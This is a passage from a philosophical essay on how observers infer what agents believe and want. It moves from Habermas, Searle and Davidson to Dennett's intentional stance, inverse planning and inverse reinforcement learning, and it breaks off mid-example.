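The way people refuse shows the difference. If a man asks a friend to give someone money, she may reply that he has no right to ask this of her. If he then threatens to tell the police about her part in a crime unless she does it, the fitting reply is that he has nothing to use against her. She is now disputing whether he can carry out his threat, not whether his request was justified.

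Strategic action can also be hidden. In another version of the example, the man makes an ordinary request but secretly wants the money to prepare for a burglary, which his friend would never support. His plan works only if she thinks he is being straightforward. The seller's accomplice at the auction acts in the same way.

In 1981, Habermas had gone further and said that a speaker must hide her perlocutionary aims to achieve them. That is true of misleading people but not of reassuring them or cheering them up, since one can say "I'm telling you this to put your mind at rest" and succeed. Habermas corrects the mistake in the 1988 essay by distinguishing several effects of the request for money. The friend hands over the money, as requested. This pleases the recipient's wife, which the speaker could have admitted he was hoping for. Only the burglary has to remain secret. This is an improvement,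 but it means that people who act communicatively can have aims beyond being understood and believed, which the 1981 definition had ruled out.

An honest bid is harder to classify because the bidder is competing with his rivals and also making an offer that the auctioneer can hold him to. Habermas allowed for such mixtures by saying that the two attitudes exclude each other only at the same level of action, so the bidder may act strategically towards his rivals and communicatively towards the auctioneer. Habermas also thought that people usually know which attitude they are taking. But a father who explains to his daughter why an early bedtime is good for her, believing every word but also badly wanting a quiet evening, might find it hard to say whether he is trying to convince her or to get her upstairs.

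In *Habermas on Communicative Action* (1985), the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat began from two doubts that he thought were connected, about where communicative actions belong among actions in general and about what Habermas meant by the term. Both questions are hard to answer because Habermas's 1981 essay defines communicative action partly by people's attitude and partly by how they coordinate their plans. Two friends arguing about whether a film was any good have the attitude but may have no plans to coordinate.

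The 1988 essay gives a better answer. The friends are trying to reach understanding, which is an elementary type of action, but they are engaged in communicative action only if something they intend to do depends on the result. This gives communicative action a clearer role in Habermas's theory, but makes it a less basic notion than its prominence there suggests.

### Weak and strong agreement

Much everyday talk does not fit the requirement that people agree on what is right, so Habermas distinguished weak and strong forms of communicative rationality in a 1996 essay.

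Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she is leaving her job in May because she wants to live by the sea. He may believe her and see that leaving makes sense given what she wants, without thinking that he or anyone else ought to want it. They have then reached understanding in the weak sense. They reach agreement in the strong sense if they both accept something, such as that the firm owes its cleaners sick pay, for the same reasons. In weak communicative action, people answer to each other for the truth and truthfulness of what they say, and in strong communicative action they also answer for the rightness of their goals.

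With this distinction, Habermas also softens his treatment of simple requests and orders. In 1981, he had counted an order not backed by a norm as strategic, even if the speaker was open about it, because he thought it rested only on her power to reward or punish the hearer. On his later view, a speaker can reach understanding in the weak sense if the hearer sees that she means what she says and has good reasons, from her own point of view, for wanting what she asks for.

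This is more realistic and brings Habermas closer to the intentionalists. To reach understanding in the weak sense, the colleague has to grasp what the woman intends and why, and Weber asked much the same of an observer. But the colleague also has to decide whether to believe her. An observer who watched her pack would not have to decide that, because she would not have told him anything.

### Does thought come before language?

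Searle criticised Grice for neglecting linguistic rules but later moved towards the intentionalists. In *Intentionality* (1983), he called the philosophy of language a branch of the philosophy of mind. As Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception*, Searle thought that words can represent things only because minds can, and that minds do not get this ability from anything else.

Searle also separated meaning something from communicating it. *Against Expressionism* illustrates this with a person who says "Property is theft" to nobody in particular. She can intend her words as a statement without intending anyone to hear them, but she cannot intend to communicate without meaning something by them. If this is right, reaching understanding cannot be what gives words their meaning.

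Habermas discusses at length Searle's example of a motorist whose car has broken down abroad. The motorist cannot speak the local language, so he draws a broken crankshaft for the mechanic. He could have made the same drawing without showing it to anyone, and Searle takes this to support the view that representing a fact comes before communicating it. Habermas replies that the drawing resembles a broken crankshaft but does not by itself state that a crankshaft is broken. He compares it to a map, which can be more or less accurate. Only what we read off the map, such as that the highest peak is 3,000 metres high, can be true or false. To read the drawing as a statement, one must already know how to represent facts, which Habermas thinks people know from language.

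Habermas is right that the drawing needs interpreting. The mechanic might take it to mean that the crankshaft is broken, that the motorist wants to buy one, or that someone should make sure this never happens. But on Searle's view the drawing gets its meaning from the motorist's mind, so it does not need a meaning of its own. To refute Searle, Habermas would have to show that nobody without a language could believe that something was broken, which he cannot do with an argument about drawings.

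Habermas also attacked Searle's way of classifying speech acts by how words relate to the world. A statement succeeds if it fits the world, and an order succeeds if the world comes to fit it. This relation is the same for a request to hand over some money and a threat to call the police unless the hearer does so. The speaker also wants the same thing in both cases, yet they are plainly different speech acts. Habermas expected Searle to reply that they are merely two ways of getting someone to do something. He answered that a justified order rests on reasons that everyone who accepts the relevant norm could recognise, whereas a threat gives a reason only to the person it is aimed at.

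A hearer who missed this difference would misunderstand what was going on. But an intentionalist could include it in the speaker's intentions. One speaker intends the hearer to comply because she has the authority to ask, while the other intends the hearer to comply out of fear of the police. The objection therefore counts against Searle's classification more than against the priority of mind over language.

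Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who worked closely with Habermas, described the dispute in *Linguistic meaning and intentionality* (1989) as the renewal of an older one over whether philosophy should start from consciousness or from language. In *Is intentionality more basic than linguistic meaning?* (1991), he allowed that mental states might come before language in the history of the species or the life of a child, but argued that language comes first when we ask how a meaning can be valid for more than one person. Someone may know what she believes without saying it, but she needs a shared language to establish that she and another person believe the same thing.

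Apel's distinction is useful because it separates two questions that Habermas treats as one in his reply to the drawing. Searle could agree that shared meanings need a shared language and still say that the ability to represent things comes from the mind. Apel disputes whether an account of that ability would also explain public meaning.

Two articles in the journal *Pragmatics* continued the argument. Leilich's *Intentionality, speech acts and communicative action* (1993) defended Habermas and Apel, concentrating on Searle's claim that intention is logically prior to speech acts. De Mulder's *Intentionality and meaning* (1993) replied that Searle's theory of intentionality is compatible with his account of speech acts. Compatibility is a weaker claim than priority, because Searle may have combined the two theories without contradiction and still not have shown which explains the other.

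The dispute also leaves a problem for Habermas. If purposive activity is one of two elementary types of action, then the running friend has a plan whether or not she ever talks about it. But Habermas says that a plan depends on how the agent interprets her situation, and he argues against Searle that it is through language that we understand how to represent facts. Purposive activity can then be elementary only in the sense that we cannot analyse it as a kind of communication. Habermas's account therefore does not settle whether a creature without a language, such as a dog running past, could also have a plan.

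## Davidson and Dennett: interpretation with and without the agent's language

Davidson denied that a dog running past could have a plan, but he did not think that language comes before thought. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, he says that we cannot analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of one or both of the others. So he asked how someone who knew nothing about a stranger's beliefs, desires or language could find out about all three, rather than trying to define any of them.

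### Radical interpretation

Davidson called this task radical interpretation in a 1973 essay of that name. He adapted it from his teacher W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider had ever learned.

Davidson thought that the interpreter could not begin with the stranger's intentions, as a Gricean might advise, because she cannot discover an intention as detailed as warning her that the 9.40 train is cancelled unless she already understands much of what the stranger says. She has to begin with something she can detect without understanding him, and Davidson chose the attitude of holding a sentence true. She can often tell from the stranger's assent or tone that he holds a sentence true, even when she has no idea what it means.

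Suppose that Kurt, standing in the rain, sincerely says "Es regnet." At least two pairs of meaning and belief would explain this.

| What the sentence means | What Kurt believes | Is he right? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | It is raining | Yes |
| The sun is shining | The sun is shining | No |

The interpreter could work out what Kurt's sentence meant if she knew what he believed, or what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, but she knows neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which she assumes that Kurt is mostly right about things he is well placed to know, such as whether he is getting wet, and so chooses the first pair.

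One remark proves little, since "Es regnet" might also mean that it is Saturday. She needs many remarks by many speakers, and Davidson suggested an order in which to use them:

1. She looks for the words that do the work of "not", "and" and "every", using the sentences that people accept whatever happens and the inferences they draw.
2. She takes sentences that people hold true at some times and not at others, such as "Es regnet", and matches them to the circumstances.
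3. She turns to sentences on which speakers disagree, or which do not vary with the surroundings, and interprets them through the words they share with sentences she already understands.

She aims for a theory that states, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson took the form of this theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had used translation to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth for granted and used it to clarify meaning. Such a theory covers sentences that nobody has used before, because it works out their truth conditions from their words. The Griceans found it hard to get from the meanings of whole messages to the meanings of words. But Davidson has a problem too if Schiffer was right that natural languages have no systematic theory of this sort.

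The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, under which the interpreter looks for consistency in what the speaker thinks, and a principle of correspondence, under which she takes him to be responding to the same features of the world as she would and to be mostly right about them. She does not do this out of kindness. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* begins with Davidson's remark that we can make sense of even the most aberrant behaviour only if we find a great deal of reason and truth in it. Someone can wrongly believe that a clock is French, but if he is also wrong about what clocks are for, what they look like and where this one is, we have no reason to say that his belief is about the clock.

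Charity allows for mistakes. In an example of Davidson's, a friend sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he calls every ketch a yawl, even in harbour and in good light, the second explanation is better.

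The principle of charity would give the wrong results if applied crudely. A stranger who has never heard of astronomy and says that the sun goes round the earth is probably wrong, and an interpreter should not reinterpret his words to make him right. In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that we should attribute to a speaker the beliefs we could understand someone having in that position, whether or not they are true. Davidson later described charity in much the same way, and this version is easier to defend.

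### From sentences to actions

So far the interpreter knows what Kurt thinks and says but not what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes his view that the reason for an action pairs a belief with a desire or other favourable attitude. The man at the auction raises his arm because he wants the clock and believes that this is a way to get it. Here too, one piece of behaviour fits several pairs. A man who bids £500 may be very fond of the clock, or he may think he can sell it for £600.

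In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to calculate the strength of both a person's desires and his beliefs from his choices among bets. But someone has to describe the bets to him, and Ramsey's method separates belief from desire by assuming that the descriptions mean the same to him as they do to the experimenter.

Davidson presented his solution in a series of lectures at Uppsala in 1980. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980) reported them in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* under the title "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action". Davidson's interpreter starts with a single attitude, the agent's preference for one sentence rather than another to be true, and need not know what either sentence means.

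He used a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which people have preferences about what is true. From the pattern of a man's preferences among simple and compound sentences, the interpreter first finds the expression that means "not both", out of which she can build "not", "and" and "or". She then puts his preferences on a scale. A sentence that is true whatever happens scores 0, since it would be no news. For any other sentence *s*, the scores for *s* and for its negation, each multiplied by how likely he thinks it is, must add up to 0:

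P(*s*) × D(*s*) + (1 − P(*s*)) × D(not *s*) = 0

Suppose that *s* scores 3 and its negation scores −1. The only probability for *s* that fits is one quarter, because ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0. So the interpreter knows how likely the man thinks *s* is before she knows what *s* means. She can then watch how his confidence in *s* changes with his surroundings, and interpret the sentence as she interpreted Kurt's remark about the rain. Once she understands the sentences, she also knows what he believes and wants.

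Davidson wanted to show that the evidence could be enough, although nobody actually gets to know people this way. His demonstration requires the man to be consistent. If the man prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no scale can represent his preferences.

The method also depends on the agent having a language. It cannot be applied to a dog, which may prefer the oak to the maple but cannot prefer one sentence to be true rather than another. This limit leaves open whether the dog has beliefs that another method could find.

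### Rationality as the standard of intelligibility

Davidson's interpreter compares a person with a consistent agent, much as Weber compared Moltke and Benedek with generals who made no mistakes. Turner (2005), in *The Continued Relevance of Weber’s Philosophy of Social Science*, argues that the two views are deeply similar. Davidson and Weber both thought that actions have causes, but neither expected a science with laws like those of physics to explain actions in terms of beliefs and desires. Both also used rationality as a standard for understanding people, knowing that people fall short of it. Davidson doubted that we have a clear idea of what would show decision theory to be false, and Weber called rational action an ideal type and did not expect an irrational general to refute it.

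According to Turner, Weber and Davidson differ over how much depends on the standard of rationality. For Weber it was the most useful of several standards. He thought that we can also recognise a typical outburst of anger, and that whether something is an action at all is a matter of degree. Davidson thought that nothing could count as thought unless it broadly met our norms of rationality, and Turner quotes him as writing that "what is too far out of line is not thought".

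Suppose a bidder sets himself a limit of £300 for a clock, still thinks the limit right, and bids £350. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. It puzzled Davidson because the man acts against his own judgement of what is best. Turner says it would not have troubled Weber, who could treat it as another familiar type of conduct. But we can recognise weakness here only if we suppose that the man wants the clock, knows that raising his arm makes an offer, and remembers his limit. If nothing he did fitted anything he wanted or believed, we could not tell weakness from a twitch. Weber was right that we understand many kinds of irrational conduct, but we do so, as Davidson rightly held, against a background of reason.

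Turner probably overstates the similarity between the two when he equates having a sense for someone with being the object of a propositional attitude, since Weber never settled what a sense was. But the two do share a standard, and it makes no reference to language, so one can ask whether a dog acts reasonably given what it has seen.

### From thought to talk

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that a creature without a language has no beliefs. In the later essay, he retells Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs straight at an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

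Davidson asked exactly what the dog is supposed to think. The oak may be the oldest tree in sight, and also the tree that the cat climbed last week. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Oedipus could have told us that he took his father for a stranger, but the dog can't tell us how it thinks of the tree, and it would behave the same way whichever description it had in mind. Davidson added that nobody can think of something as a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and he saw little in a dog's behaviour to suggest such beliefs.

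These questions show that it is hard to say what the dog believes. They do not show that it believes nothing, and Davidson offered a further argument for that:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It has the concept of belief only if it grasps that a belief can be mistaken.
3. It can grasp this only if it communicates with others in a language.
4. So a creature without a language has no beliefs.

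To support the first premise, Davidson described a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. He held that the man can be surprised, and not just startled, only if he is aware that his belief was false. Davidson also held that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise.

In support of the third, Davidson compared a solitary creature to someone bolted to the ground, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance. A second observer would supply another line of sight. Verheggen explains in *Donald Davidson* that he called this "triangulation", in which a creature interacts at once with another creature and with the world they share. If you and I both react to the cat, and to each other's reactions, we can notice when our reactions differ and ask which of us is wrong. Davidson admitted that he could not prove this was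 the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth, but he had no idea what another way might be.

That is a serious gap, but critics have objected most to the first premise. The man with the empty pocket has to change his mind about the pocket, but it is less clear that he also has to think about his earlier state of mind. When the dog hears the cat in the maple and leaves the oak, it seems to correct a mistake without thinking that it was mistaken.

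The premise also looks stronger than it is because "the concept of belief" has a weaker and a stronger sense. If having the concept only requires some sensitivity to being wrong, believers may well need it, but then a dog may have it. If it requires being able to think about beliefs as beliefs, language may be necessary, but Davidson has not shown that every believer can do this. Experiments on infants and apes bear on how far a creature can have the first ability without the second.

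*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces Davidson's conclusion to the constraints on a radical interpreter, which may explain why he found it plausible that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. An interpreter needs that concept, because she has to ask whether Kurt is right about the rain. But Kurt only has to be interpretable. Davidson extended the requirement to Kurt by holding that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another, but someone who believes the dog can think has no reason to grant this.

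Diana Couto rejects the common view that Davidson regarded creatures without language as mindless machines, and proposes a more charitable reading. On any reading, Davidson had an answer to the claim that we cannot explain a dog's behaviour without attributing beliefs to it. He pointed out that someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better explanation of a missile's turns than that it wants to hit the aeroplane, but would still be wrong.

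### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett gives much more weight to successful prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer as its main example and describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the "physical stance", one would trace the current through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the "design stance", one would follow its program, assuming nothing has broken, but the best programs were already too complicated for this, even for their designers. An opponent therefore does better to take the "intentional stance" and ask which move would be most reasonable for a player who wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

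*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) sets out the procedure for taking the intentional stance. We decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the stance usefully narrows the options even when it does not single out one move. Like Weber with his generals, we begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate as the evidence requires.

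None of this requires the agent to say anything. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go for the cheese. We can also predict that Malcolm's dog will stay at the oak until something draws its attention to the maple. In 1971 Dennett had said only that it is useful to treat such things as if they had beliefs. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and abundantly in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

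Language still makes a difference. Nobody could tell from a man's silent behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and Dennett doubts that a creature without language could come to want anything so specific. But words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many, though he may have had no number in mind. When Davidson asks whether the dog thinks of the tree as the oak or as the oldest tree in sight, he may be asking for a precision that beliefs acquire only when people put them into words.

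### Lecterns and thermostats

One objection to the intentional stance is that it lets us attribute beliefs and desires to anything. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new prediction, since we already knew that the lectern would not move and made up the belief and desire to suit.

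A thermostat is harder to exclude from the class of believers. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer can explain it without mentioning beliefs, but a sufficiently clever physicist could perhaps do the same for people, and Dennett did not want having beliefs to depend on how clever the observer is. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's finger movements and vocal cord vibrations as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

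Dennett therefore counts the thermostat as a believer, though a very poor one. It can hardly have a belief about heat, because with a different sensor it could just as well control the water level in a tank. We could give it eyes to see people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the better our reasons for saying that its beliefs are about the temperature of the room. Dennett finds no point between thermostat and person at which real belief begins.

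Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, draws a line lower down with a "unity condition", which requires a goal to bring together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. The condition resembles his test for animals that flee from leopards. A thermostat does one thing for one mechanical reason, so attributing a belief and a desire to it adds nothing. This is a better reason for excluding thermostats than the fact that we are clever enough to understand them. The chess computer is a less clear case, because its program covers all its moves, but in a form that is no use to an opponent.

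### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what the intentional stance discovers. He prints a grid of 900 dots that form five black squares, with some of the dots wrong. One could list every dot, but it is shorter to say "five black squares" and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

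He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its behaviour by applying the rule to every cell for thousands of generations or, with a small risk of error, by working out White's best move. On this view, beliefs and desires belong to the shorter description and need not correspond to separate items in the machine or the brain. The test also rules out astrology, since people have made money selling horoscopes but not betting on their predictions.

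Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds this notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate, and complains that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs are related to physical facts. He finds Davidson's patterns more realistic, but still not realistic enough. His complaint has some force in the case of the missile, whose pursuit of an aeroplane is a real pattern by Dennett's test. Knowing this does not tell us whether the missile "wants" to hit the aeroplane in anything like the way a pilot does.

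Dennett says he is less of a realist than Davidson. Both accept that two interpretations may fit a person equally well. Davidson compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks the interpretations can differ by more than a choice of scale. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a good method of predicting what Ella will do, and each allows for some errors. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can count this among his errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

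A critic may object that someone who was wrong about Ella's suicide did not understand her, however often he was right about her dinner. Dennett can agree that the suicide matters far more than the dinner. But Jones may still do as well as Brown over the long run, with no pattern in their errors that would help either of them improve. If so, Dennett thinks, there is no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

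## Whether behaviour alone can show what an agent wants

Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have built mathematical models of the kind of reasoning that Dennett's intentional stance involves. Their results bear on the second of the three questions, whether an observer can know an agent's purposes when the agent says nothing.

### Planning in reverse

To plan, we start with a goal and work out what to do. An observer starts with what someone does and works back to the goal, which psychologists call inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

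P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is how likely the observer thought the goal was before she saw the action. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. The observer estimates it by assuming that people mostly choose sensible means to their ends.

Suppose a woman walks into the viewing room before the auction. The clock is on the left and a chair is on the right, and an onlooker thinks she is equally likely to have come for either. She steps left. Someone who wanted the clock would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted the chair with probability 0.3, because a crowd partly blocks the direct way to the chair. Multiplying each figure by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the probability that she wants the clock rises to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. A second step to the left,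 with the same figures, would raise it to 0.88. But if nine visitors in ten come for the chair, the probability that she wants the clock is only 0.23 after the first step.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with a wall and three places marked A, B and C, and told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of these places. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. If the alien walked round the wall anyway, people thought B less likely than they did when the wall was solid, so they were comparing the alien's path with one it could have taken.

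The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the alien has one goal and keeps it. In the second, it may change its goal on the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, like someone who posts a letter on the way home. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest step and picks the place that step leads towards.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal from one or more starting points and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new one. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

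| | One fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging the goal during the walk** | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| **Judging an earlier goal afterwards** | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| **Predicting a new route** | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most steps lead towards the alien's goal. It failed when the latest step pointed equally towards A and B but the alien had earlier ignored the shortcut to B. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb rated them almost equal. So people seem to consider the whole path. But no single model was best throughout, which suggests that people use different ideas of what a goal is for different tasks.

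These correlations measure how closely the models match people's judgements, not whether the judgements are true. The researchers also helped the participants a lot by telling them in words that the dot was an agent and, in the first two experiments, by marking its possible goals. In the models, the agent knew the whole maze, so nobody had to separate what it wanted from what it believed.

Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, since an observer can add a subgoal for every turn. They therefore give complicated goals a lower prior probability, so that a detour counts as evidence of a subgoal only if it is large or the alien repeats it. Participants in the third experiment judged in much the same way, becoming more confident in a subgoal when the alien went further out of its way and when it passed through the same spot from different starting points.

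### Many wants, one way of behaving

Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related task in computer science, is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its policy. The reward function describes what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The policy describes what the agent does by giving the action it takes, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

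Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the same policy can be optimal under many reward functions. The simplest is a constant, which gives every outcome the same reward. If the woman in the viewing room cares equally about every outcome, stepping left is as good as anything else she could do. This explanation is easy to dismiss because it would fit a step to the right just as well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant, but what people want does not always favour their behaviour by the widest margin.

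Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. A man takes the number 9 bus every morning. Does he want to get to his office, or does he just like the number 9? Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can fit anyone's behaviour perfectly by supposing that he likes each action itself to the extent that he tends to choose it. This is a special case of a general result. Take any reward function *r* and give every situation *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*). Then define a new reward function:

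*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h*(*s*)

Here *a* is the action, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the next step compared with this one. The new function adds an amount when he arrives in a situation and subtracts an amount when he leaves it. Over a long journey these amounts cancel, except for the one subtracted at the starting point, which is the same whatever he does. The ranking of his plans therefore doesn't change, and he behaves exactly as before.

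Recent work has made this limit more precise but has not removed it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to such credits and charges. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, and also leaves the rewards for what never happens undetermined. The problem arises under different assumptions about how people choose. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an agent who always chooses the best action and two kinds of agent who choose with some randomness, and in each case more than one reward function fits the behaviour.

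An observer can learn more if circumstances change. Suppose the bus company reroutes the number 9 so that it no longer passes the man's office. If he switches to another bus, he wanted to get to the office rather than to ride the number 9. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that differ enough in what actions lead to. This supports Bennett's view that flexible behaviour is evidence of a goal. But the man has to know that the route has changed. If he stays on the number 9, he may be fond of it, or he may not know about the change.

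Beliefs therefore raise the same problem that Davidson's interpreter faced. If a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, 20 numbers fully describe how he tends to act, but Rawat and Rust calculate that 321 are needed to describe his preferences, his beliefs about what his actions lead to, and his patience. An observer has to assume some of these to find the rest. For example, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are playing, and inferred from the direction of their serves what they believed about their chances.

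It is reasonable to assume that a tennis player wants to win, but anyone who assumes this already knows the rules of tennis. This fits Winch's account, since the observer relies on a shared practice to infer what the player probably wants. She can't be certain, because the player may have taken a bribe to lose.

What rivals want is even harder to infer, because each responds to what the other does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that would lead to nearly the same best responses, rather than an agent's exact rewards. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen the players use only one fixed pair of strategies. For example, someone who has watched two dealers each stick to a routine at a single sale may not be able to tell how either would respond to a bolder opponent.

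For many purposes, we don't need to know exactly what an agent wants. Rawat and Rust describe research that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer what travellers look for in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A traveller who wants a pleasant drive needs a good recommendation, and may not care which of several equivalent reward functions produced it.

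### The agent who chooses badly

So far the observer has assumed that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she can learn without this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns what the agent wants into what it does and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to work out both parts from it.

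Without further assumptions, she cannot rule out any reward function. For any wants we care to name, we can imagine a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function together, and argue that this does not help:

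1. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reconstruct the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of program produce some absurd pairs. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts as it does regardless. In another, it wants only to do exactly what it does at each moment. In a third, it wants to avoid exactly that and always makes the worst choice.
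3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. We can also take the true pair and reverse both parts, so that the agent wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. This adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The reversal shows what goes wrong in the viewing room. The onlooker had considered two women, one who wants the clock and one who wants the chair. Now she adds two more, who choose perversely. One wants to stay away from the clock but chooses as badly as a sensible clock-hunter chooses well, so she also steps left with probability 0.8. The other wants to stay away from the chair and steps left with probability 0.3. If all four are equally likely at first, one step to the left gives these results:

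| | Chance of stepping left | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible, wants the clock** | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| **Sensible, wants the chair** | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| **Perverse, wants to avoid the clock** | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| **Perverse, wants to avoid the chair** | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The onlooker can now be fairly confident that the clock matters to the woman, but she cannot tell whether the woman wants it or wants to avoid it. Watching more steps, or watching the woman in a different room, will not help, because a perverse woman behaves exactly like a sensible woman with the opposite desire. If the onlooker initially thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the woman is perverse, she will still think so at the end, so her confidence that the woman is sensible comes from that initial assumption rather than from what she observes.

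Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a human would be more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that this claim about complexity is a conjecture. The argument from reversal does not depend on it, but it assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to make the true pair short.

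Davidson's principle of charity rules out the perverse woman. If someone reliably gets round every obstacle to reach the clock, it is hard to see what it could mean to say that she wants to avoid it. That seems the right answer when all of someone's behaviour supposedly runs against her wants, but charity is a condition the observer brings to the evidence, so behaviour alone is still not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann call such conditions "normative assumptions". They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

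Charity helps less with ordinary failings, such as when the bidder goes over his own limit. If he does this at every sale, a method that allows only for random slips will imply that he wanted the clocks more than he said. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the standard calculation can find a reward function for any policy that gives every action some chance, but that this function need not be what people actually want if they do not choose in the way the calculation assumes. To tell weakness from a change of mind, we need to know what the bidder thinks of his limit, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him.

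### Words as choices

Asking people what they want does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because speech is also behaviour. If the woman says "I've come for the clock", her perverse counterpart says it too. But an observer who has already assumed that people are mostly sensible can apply that assumption to what they say.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman did this in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), which introduced what researchers now call rational speech act models. In these models, a hearer treats an utterance as a choice and asks which goal would make it a reasonable one. Suppose that three lots stand on a table: a brass clock, a brass lamp and a wooden clock. A dealer wants the porter to fetch one of them but has time for only one word, and he says "brass". The porter can reason in three steps:

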